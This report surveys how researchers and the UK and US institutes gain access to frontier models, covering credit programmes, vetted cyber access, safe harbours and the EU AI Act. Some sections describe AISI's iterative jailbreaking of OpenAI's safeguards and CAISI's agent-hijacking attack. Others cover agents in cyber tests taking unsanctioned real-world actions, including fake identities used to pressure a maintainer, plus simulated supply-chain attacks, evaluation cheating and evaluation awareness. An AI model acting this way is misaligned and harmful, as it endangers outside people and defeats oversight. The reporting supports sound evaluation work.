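The number of trials a researcher can run with $1,000 in API credits depends on the experiment. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 50 million tokens, or 50,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. That is enough to measure quite precisely how often a model repeats a falsehood. But if the researcher is testing an agent that uses 2 million tokens per task, $1,000 buys only 25 runs. A failure that occurs in one run in ten has about a 7 per cent chance of never appearing in 25 runs.

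API credits matter to researchers with little money, and OpenAI particularly encourages early-career researchers with limited funds to apply. With support from the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) surveyed six developers for *External researcher access to closed foundation models* and found that the cost of thorough research unfairly excluded some people. Their first recommendation to industry was subsidised access.

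Neither programme gives grant holders deeper access than other API customers have. They can use fine-tuning or log-probabilities only if the ordinary API offers them for a model. Anthropic excludes non-public and experimental models from its programme and reserves them for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". It doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API. Instead, it points researchers to a preview on Amazon's cloud service, with a link to a July 2024 announcement about Claude 3 Haiku, a small model several generations old.

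This limits what a grant holder can study. OpenAI suggests several questions to applicants, including how its models work "mechanistically" and whether researchers can extract knowledge that a model holds but doesn't state. The probes in the previous section address the second question, but they need activations, which the credits don't provide. An applicant could look for indirect evidence in the model's outputs, or do the internal work on an open-weight model and use the credits for comparison. The topic list on OpenAI's separate application page leaves out interpretability and includes economic effects and interface design, which are better suited to API access.

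Both companies have separate offers for scientists who want to use AI in their work rather than study it. OpenAI's is much larger. It is giving 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), and each can invite four colleagues from the same institution. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a package of model access, training and practical support for scientific work. Anthropic (2026) gives API credits for scientific projects, particularly in biology and other life sciences. A safety researcher could learn about a model through these offers, but only what any user can see.

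### One call for access to unreleased models

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to use the company's next frontier models before release. It suggested that researchers build new tests of dangerous capabilities, or stage controlled demonstrations of serious harm that the models might cause without further safeguards, preferably harm that existing models and tools couldn't produce.

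Early access lets a researcher prepare tests before the public starts using the model and report problems while the developer can still delay or change the release. OpenAI presented the scheme as an addition to its formal safety testing and its work with outside testers, so the applicants' findings had no set place in the decision to release. The call didn't mention activations, fine-tuning or a version without refusals, and it gave no minimum period of access.

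Applications closed on 10 January 2025, and OpenAI's page for the call gives no date for another round, so academics can't currently use this route to test models before release.

### Fellowships

Fellowships let researchers work with a developer's staff, but do not necessarily give them more access to its models. Anthropic's Fellows Program pays people to work on AI safety for four months with mentors from the company. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship. This work includes Petri, one of the tools in AuditBench.

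For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic told applicants that fellows would "primarily use external infrastructure (e.g. open-source models, public APIs)". This wording allows for exceptions, but Anthropic didn't promise any. A fellow who wants to work on activations will probably have to use an open-weight model. Her mentor may teach her how Anthropic studies Claude's internals, which could improve her work on the open model, but she still couldn't check a result about Claude.

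### Vetted access for cybersecurity work

Security researchers complain instead that the models refuse to help them. Someone who maintains a program and someone who plans to break into it may ask for its vulnerabilities in identical words, so safeguards against the attacker also block the maintainer. Many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

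OpenAI vets users who want access to its models for cybersecurity work. It announced a pilot in February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* and promised $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The programme is now called Daybreak. Since August 2026 it has had two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for more dangerous tasks such as developing working exploits.

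The tiers differ in which safeguards they relax. For ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, separate systems screen each request and may block it, and the model itself is trained to refuse some requests. When OpenAI introduced the tiers, Blue removed the screening for Sol but kept the trained refusals. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to refuse less and to perform better on certain security tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the share of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, that each arrangement completed.

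| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made a difference of only half a percentage point, so nearly all the refusals in this test came from the model's own training. An outsider with ordinary access couldn't have worked this out, for the reason Casper and colleagues gave. But OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with advanced requests, so the figures don't measure how much Blue helps with the routine defensive work it is meant for.

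Researchers measuring dangerous capabilities can't treat Red as a helpful-only version of Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber has learned new skills as well as losing refusals, and a high score could come from either change. It also isn't uniformly stronger than Sol, so researchers can't assume that a result from one model holds for the other. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse in one of OpenAI's tests, which asked an agent to find and report vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

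Both tiers provide black-box access. Users reach the models through ChatGPT, the API and Codex, and OpenAI does not list access to activations, gradients or weights among the benefits.

An individual can apply for Blue if she is at least 18, has a paid plan, verifies her identity and protects her account with a physical security key. Red is open only to approved business and enterprise organisations, though a few individuals have access as an exception. It is unclear whether a university laboratory would qualify. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

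Blue is least useful on the models that safety researchers have most reason to test. As of November 2026, it reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept their standard safeguards unless the user had Red. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users too.

Daybreak also limits users to authorised security work on systems that they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's examples include code review, malware analysis and penetration testing, none of which is research on the model itself. A researcher could perhaps run a capability test against her own machines under these terms. But OpenAI also judges applicants on how much they can strengthen cybersecurity, and a paper about a model's failures may not seem to contribute much to that.

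Anthropic has a comparable scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, to which outside organisations can apply.

### The access that disappeared in August 2026

Users can also lose their approval for Daybreak. In August 2026 several users of Blue complained in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One wrote that access had worked for more than a month and then disappeared without an email or a warning. OpenAI's support staff blamed a technical issue that had affected a limited number of people, and told the user to apply again. The second application failed, with a message saying that either OpenAI couldn't verify the user's identity or the account was ineligible. Support said it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

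Two more users in the thread described similar losses, which one of them dated to 19 August. The three users' reports are unverified and don't show how many other people were affected. OpenAI confirmed on its help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It called this its own error and apologised. It told people who had received an email about the problem to reapply under the current rules, but said approval wasn't guaranteed.

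OpenAI didn't explain the issue. It said that it "corrected" the process and then removed access, which would fit a fault that had let some accounts through without a proper check. Such a fault would also explain why a user could pass the first time and fail the second. It would have given OpenAI a reason to check these people again, but they couldn't find out what they had failed. The help page at that time ruled out retries and appeals. A later version allows another attempt where the verification process offers one, but support staff still can't overrule a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

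A researcher halfway through a study could lose access to the model in the same way. She would then have to drop the remaining tests or run them with ordinary safeguards, and those results wouldn't be comparable with her earlier ones.

### Suspended accounts and the safe-harbour proposal

Researchers risked losing access before the cyber programmes existed. Testing whether users can talk a model out of its safeguards requires sending the kind of prompts that the usage policy forbids, and abuse-detection systems may flag the researcher as an abuser. Anthropic applies its normal enforcement even to researchers with grants, and acts when an organisation's prompts reach its thresholds for violations. OpenAI also holds grant holders to its policies, and those it suspends by mistake can appeal through the help centre like anyone else.

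Anthropic has two alternatives for this kind of work. A researcher who already collaborates closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process. If the request is approved, Anthropic labels the researcher's account as exempt. Researchers who work on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) can apply to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws. The exemption is more useful for open-ended research, but researchers who know nobody at the company can't ask for it.

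Longpre and colleagues proposed a more general solution in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow certain rules. The 23 authors wanted legal and technical protection for researchers, journalists and artists who evaluate AI products in good faith, Goldman reported in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*. They argued that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibit research on a model's vulnerabilities.

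The legal part would stop a company from suing a researcher over good-faith testing, and the technical part would stop it from closing her account for the same work. She needs both because, with only one, she could still lose her account in the middle of an experiment or fear a lawsuit when she publishes.

It is hard for a company to tell who is acting in good faith. Someone who wants instructions for an attack can claim to be a researcher, so the company can't exempt everyone who asks. If it checks applicants itself, it can turn away the people most likely to embarrass it. Rules about conduct, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it, are easier to apply fairly than judgements about motive. But these rules work better for a leaked password than for a model's bias or habit of deception, which the developer may not be able to fix quickly or may not regard as a flaw.

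Developers have adopted parts of this. Harrington and Vermeulen found in August 2024 that some companies already had safe harbours in their vulnerability-reporting programmes, but doubted that the protection was broad enough to stop legal risk from discouraging research. Anthropic's labelled accounts give a small group some of the technical protection. Daybreak does the same for approved security work, although its users remain subject to OpenAI's policies and, as the August complaints showed, can lose access without an effective appeal. Neither company's credit programme includes a general exemption for safety research.

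### What has changed since the 2024 survey

Harrington and Vermeulen's survey covered OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection, and much of it still applies to the programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that some developers subsidised API use and many sold fine-tuning, but researchers often couldn't get base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Developers also kept their training data private for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. The credit programmes of 2026 don't supply base models or training data, and they don't include the fast-track appeals that Harrington and Vermeulen recommended for researchers.

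In 2024, researchers often had no access to the filters around a model, so they couldn't tell how the model behaved without those filters. Vetted cyber access now lets approved Blue users send the same request to some models with the screening on and off, but only for security work. They still can't examine the filter itself.

Harrington and Vermeulen's main criticism was that the developers control admission. A company can favour research that suits its priorities or threatens its business less, and outsiders have trouble detecting this when the selection is opaque. Anthropic doesn't explain rejections. That is understandable with thousands of applications a month, and it isn't evidence of bias, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic favours research in this way.

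Their remedy was a research access programme run by an independent intermediary, which they expected would need action from policymakers. Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a broadly similar right to request data from very large online platforms for studying systemic risks. Two non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used it to ask Microsoft for data on the public's use of Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The article was written for platform data, though, and a researcher who wanted a model's activations would probably need a different law.

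## Testing by the UK and US government institutes

Developers regularly give two government bodies access to frontier models before release, often with safeguards switched off, which neither credit programme offers. These bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the sandbagging game on Llama 3.3 70B, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers provide the models voluntarily, and neither body relies on a legal right like the one in the Digital Services Act.

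### Voluntary agreements

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Even so, it had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. In April 2024 it agreed with its US counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them.

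The US body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST said at the time that the institute would work closely with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also states that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the government's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identifies the earlier partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

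NIST describes the terms only broadly. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other parts of government can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

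NIST's announcement doesn't specify a minimum period of access, what a developer must supply, who may publish the findings or which clauses CAISI renegotiated. The stated purpose has shifted from "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in 2024 towards national security and international competition, but outsiders can't tell from this whether CAISI now gets more or less access to a model.

### The executive order of June 2026

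President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework has three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified benchmarks of the model's cyber capabilities.
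- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can choose those trusted partners together.

Thirty days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum and has no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. The order also rules out using this provision to create a compulsory licence or pre-clearance for new models.

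The order doesn't name CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on CAISI's evaluations, since much of the government's technical expertise is there. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, whereas the order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. Only the government and the developers it chooses to inform will be able to check how a model scored on a classified benchmark.

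Sources disagree about whether participation is voluntary in practice. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises a CNBC report from July 2026, in which two unnamed sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who get their cyber models, including OpenAI's list for Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. But the administration had blocked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the month before, and restored access only after weeks of negotiations. After that, Anthropic might hesitate to decline a voluntary request.

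### Britain's access in autumn 2026

AISI soon found that its access depended on the US government as well as on the developers. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cited anonymous Politico sources who said the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until the US government had tested them. AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

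On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the latest models before release and was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all the models being tested. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as a change of US policy, which Narayan had lobbied for. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

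### One safeguard test from first access to publication

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) follows a British test from start to finish. In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those planned for two products. One was GPT-5 and the other was ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI provided:

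- prototypes of safeguards that were not public;
- helpful-only versions of its models;
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the chain of thought of the separate models that monitor conversations;
- test configurations with chosen safeguards switched off, along with the system that bans accounts.

AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat the safeguards on many different forbidden requests. When the system blocked a disguised question, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning, see what had given the question away, and change that part. An ordinary attacker learns only whether the system blocked the question.

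Switching off individual safeguards saves testers even more effort. Suppose the first of two filters stops 99 per cent of attacks. A tester would need about 10,000 attempts to get 100 through to the second filter, but only 100 if the first were switched off. The tester also learns which filter failed, which helps the developer fix it.

In each round, AISI reported a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard, and AISI attacked the new version. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations when a finding required them. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. One set of flaws had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

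The testers had about three months, far longer than the week or less that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4. The public learned the results only after OpenAI had released both ChatGPT Agent, in July, and GPT-5, in August. OpenAI published its account of the testing on 12 September, and AISI published its own post the next day.

OpenAI reports that AISI concluded the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably be banned before succeeding. This is reassuring only if a banned attacker can't easily return under another name or spread the attempts over many accounts. The test also provides little evidence of how much biological knowledge the models had, because it targeted their safeguards.

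### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI also worked on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. OpenAI gave it early access, which helped its specialists understand the architecture. That knowledge helped them find two new vulnerabilities when they attacked the product after its release. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used these to take over the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

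At first CAISI thought the vulnerabilities were useless because other protections would block an attack. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them.

Someone who only sent questions to the language model would probably have missed this attack, because half of it depended on ordinary flaws in the software around the model. It isn't clear that access to the model's activations would have helped either. But CAISI carried out the attack on a product that anyone could buy, so a skilled independent researcher might have found the same flaws. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer the search would have taken without the early access. NIST says that CAISI's research, done in partnership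 with AISI, led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Capability tests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mythos Preview

The institutes also test what models can do. They published their first joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, and OpenAI's o1, on 18 December 2024. They called both pre-deployment evaluations, but the companies had released the models on 22 October and 5 December, before the reports came out. The developers could therefore use the findings before release, but customers and other researchers couldn't. In that first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best then available.

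AISI now uses two kinds of test for cyber capabilities. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a series of attacks on a simulated network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, and a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network.

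The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, improved on earlier models in the capture-the-flag tasks and improved significantly in the simulated attacks. It passed an average of 68.6 per cent of the expert-level tasks, compared with 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 48.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

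In May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. This was the second set of British results for "Mythos Preview" in about a month, so anyone citing either set has to specify the checkpoint.

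GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and the newer Mythos Preview in six of ten. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent. If the two models were equally good at the task, one of them would still get at least six of the eight successes by chance about one time in six. Ten attempts are therefore too few to rank the models with confidence, but a single success is enough to show that a model can complete the intrusion, which is usually what a government most needs to know.

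AISI also found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured ability, so a low score may reflect a small budget. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who sees only the total score might count cheating as success, which is one reason AISI has put so much work into tools for reading transcripts.

### Models that acted on real systems

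In late July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two cyber ranges, or simulated networks for testing attacks, in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation.

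| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

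The Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, so the rate of one in five can't be compared directly with other models' rates. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Sol might have behaved differently if Mythos 5 had never run, and anyone repeating the experiment would start with an internet that earlier runs had changed.

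AISI's own set-up contributed to the agents' overstepping. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits, although agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents what they weren't allowed to do on the internet. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counts five possible contributing factors in AISI's 35-page technical report. AISI's analysis gave mixed results on the agent's awareness, and AISI couldn't say when the agent understood that its actions were real or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test.

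AISI's general security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August. It also planned a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents.

A similar failure had occurred at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models for cyber capabilities. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A target's made-up name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the website there, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported models hacking into real organisations during standard safety tests in the previous month.

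### Tighter conditions for outside tests

OpenAI responded on 4 August by announcing a review of its rules for outside testing. The review would cover how to identify riskier evaluations, agree on their scope, and judge requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. OpenAI also planned to set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring and when a test must stop, and to establish how testers report incidents. It said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. But meeting each of these conditions takes money and staff time, which a government institute probably has and a university group of three people may not.

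The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most evaluation work after finishing a first phase of changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs its tests and their environments. Staff now have to justify internet access for an evaluation, which cyber ranges used to have by default.

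This makes the tests safer but can make them less realistic. An agent that can't download a tool may fail at a task that an attacker using the same model would complete. AISI says it is trying to preserve realism. One way is to simulate the outside world as well, as a later study did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

AISI reported on 28 September that, in these simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other software depends on. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the targets were simulated maintainers of open-source projects.

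OpenAI reported a change in the other direction in its system card for Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol (34 versus 73, according to Socket). The two results can both be right, because everyday programming rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, and AISI's simulations probably gave it more of one. A reader who had only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

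### Safeguards, system information and activations

OpenAI gave the institutes information about how its systems worked and access to models with fewer safeguards. It called this work some of the deepest public-private collaboration on evaluating AI systems.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models with safeguards reduced or off | Helpful-only models; cyber classifiers disabled | Provided "frequently", according to NIST |
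| Information about the system | Safeguard prototypes, misuse guidance, monitors' chain of thought | Early access that helped it understand ChatGPT Agent's architecture |
| Activations, gradients or weights of a closed model | None mentioned by OpenAI or in AISI's incident report | None mentioned by OpenAI or NIST |

Nothing that OpenAI lists would let AISI train a probe on GPT-5 or build a steering vector for it.

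One of the institutes may have had white-box access to a closed model without describing it in these accounts, particularly since CAISI can work in classified settings. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no public evidence that any external evaluator had piloted such access. It is sensible to assume that an institute's published result is based on the model's outputs unless the report mentions internals.

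AISI has people who could use deeper access. In July 2025 it introduced its research on "white box control", which uses a model's internals to help keep an untrustworthy model from doing harm. Its blue team also used activation probes on Llama 3.3 in the sandbagging game, but that model is open-weight, so AISI needed no developer's permission to read its activations. AISI has also taken part in a pilot of secure enclaves, hardware that isolates a computation and can prove which code it ran. In July 2026 it described attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. That work gives testers more access to a developer's operations than a chat window does, but it is not the same as reading a model's activations.

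### What other researchers can get from the institutes

Developers make their access agreements with the institutes, so a university researcher can't apply to use AISI's or CAISI's access as she can apply for API credits. CAISI brings in evaluators from other parts of government, and AISI shares work with partner institutes abroad, such as Australia's. For other researchers, the most direct route is a job at AISI or CAISI.

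Outside researchers can get funding from AISI more easily than access to unreleased models. AISI's Alignment Project announced funding for 60 research projects in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million. An earlier programme offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on how society can withstand risks from AI. In November 2024, AISI also offered a bounty for new evaluations and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. A researcher could contribute a test through such a scheme without seeing the unreleased models.

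AISI's public software is open to everyone. It released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, in April 2024. Inspect handles the prompts, lets a model use tools or hold a conversation of several turns, and can have a second model grade the answers. AISI has since added:

- Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests;
- a sandboxing toolkit, for running agents in isolation;
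- ControlArena, for experiments on restraining models that might misbehave;
- Inspect Scout and Transect, for analysing transcripts;
- optstop, which stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough.

With these tools, a researcher can run a published test on a model she already has access to and share the code so that others can repeat it. If AISI tested a model with its classifiers off, a researcher who runs the same test on the commercial version may get a lower score because the classifiers block her requests. Open-weight models avoid this problem. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of one, the Chinese model Kimi K3, in July 2026.

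## Access under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

In the European Union, a regulator can demand access to a model without the developer's consent, which the British and American institutes need. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. It adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

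### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's first power, under *Article 91*, is to ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This is outside-the-box access, since a provider can answer entirely in documents.

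Under *Article 92*, on the same European Commission website, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so for two reasons:

- to check that the provider complies with the Act, if the information from Article 91 isn't enough;
- to investigate EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel.

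The first reason covers any general-purpose model, but the Office has to try an information request first, which the second reason doesn't require. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* presents the panel's alert as the second trigger, but the Act's words "in particular" suggest that the Office could act without one.

Article 92 lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights or activations, so a provider might have argued that an API was enough. The Commission answered most of that argument in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lists what a request may include:

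- API access and "internal access";
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction with the model.

The last item seems to cover recording activations and steering the model, although the regulation uses neither term. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can also compute gradients. The regulation allows every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and doesn't limit access to that. On paper, this exceeds the "access parity" that Apollo Research wants for outside evaluators. But the access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a provider could object if the Commission demanded weights for a test that needed only questions and answers.

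The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the provider can't learn the test questions.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

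A rich developer might afford that, but losing the European market would probably cost it more. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market by interim order if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

### Who can evaluate for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them from its scientific panel, from a list it draws up after an open call, or through public procurement. In June 2026 it appointed 60 people to the panel for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

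Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but it could count against the organisations with the most experience of closed models, since they usually gained it by working with developers. The provider can object to an expert on grounds of independence or competence.

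Experts also have to keep sensitive information confidential, so an academic could examine a model's weights for the Commission and still be unable to publish what she learned.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The Act leaves most testing to the providers. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help them comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this would mean about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

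Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers everyone who evaluates a model for a signatory, including its own staff. They should receive "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought, and the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. They should also get:

- relevant information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), training data and past test results;
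- enough time, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable in most cases;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support to rerun tests and fix faults that lower a model's score.

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as their own teams, and to give the evaluators adequate access on the same terms as those teams. Evaluators count as independent if they don't depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and are free to reach their own conclusions. The definition does not specify how large a fee would make an evaluator financially dependent.

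External evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must agree to protect any confidential information they need. For evaluation teams in general, the Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Many university groups have that expertise but may find it harder to meet a developer's security requirements.

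A signatory doesn't need external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already assessed, or which was on the market before the Code. The new model can't score materially higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks or create materially different ways for the risk to occur. This exemption should rarely cover a model that is more capable than its predecessors, but it could cover a smaller or cheaper one.

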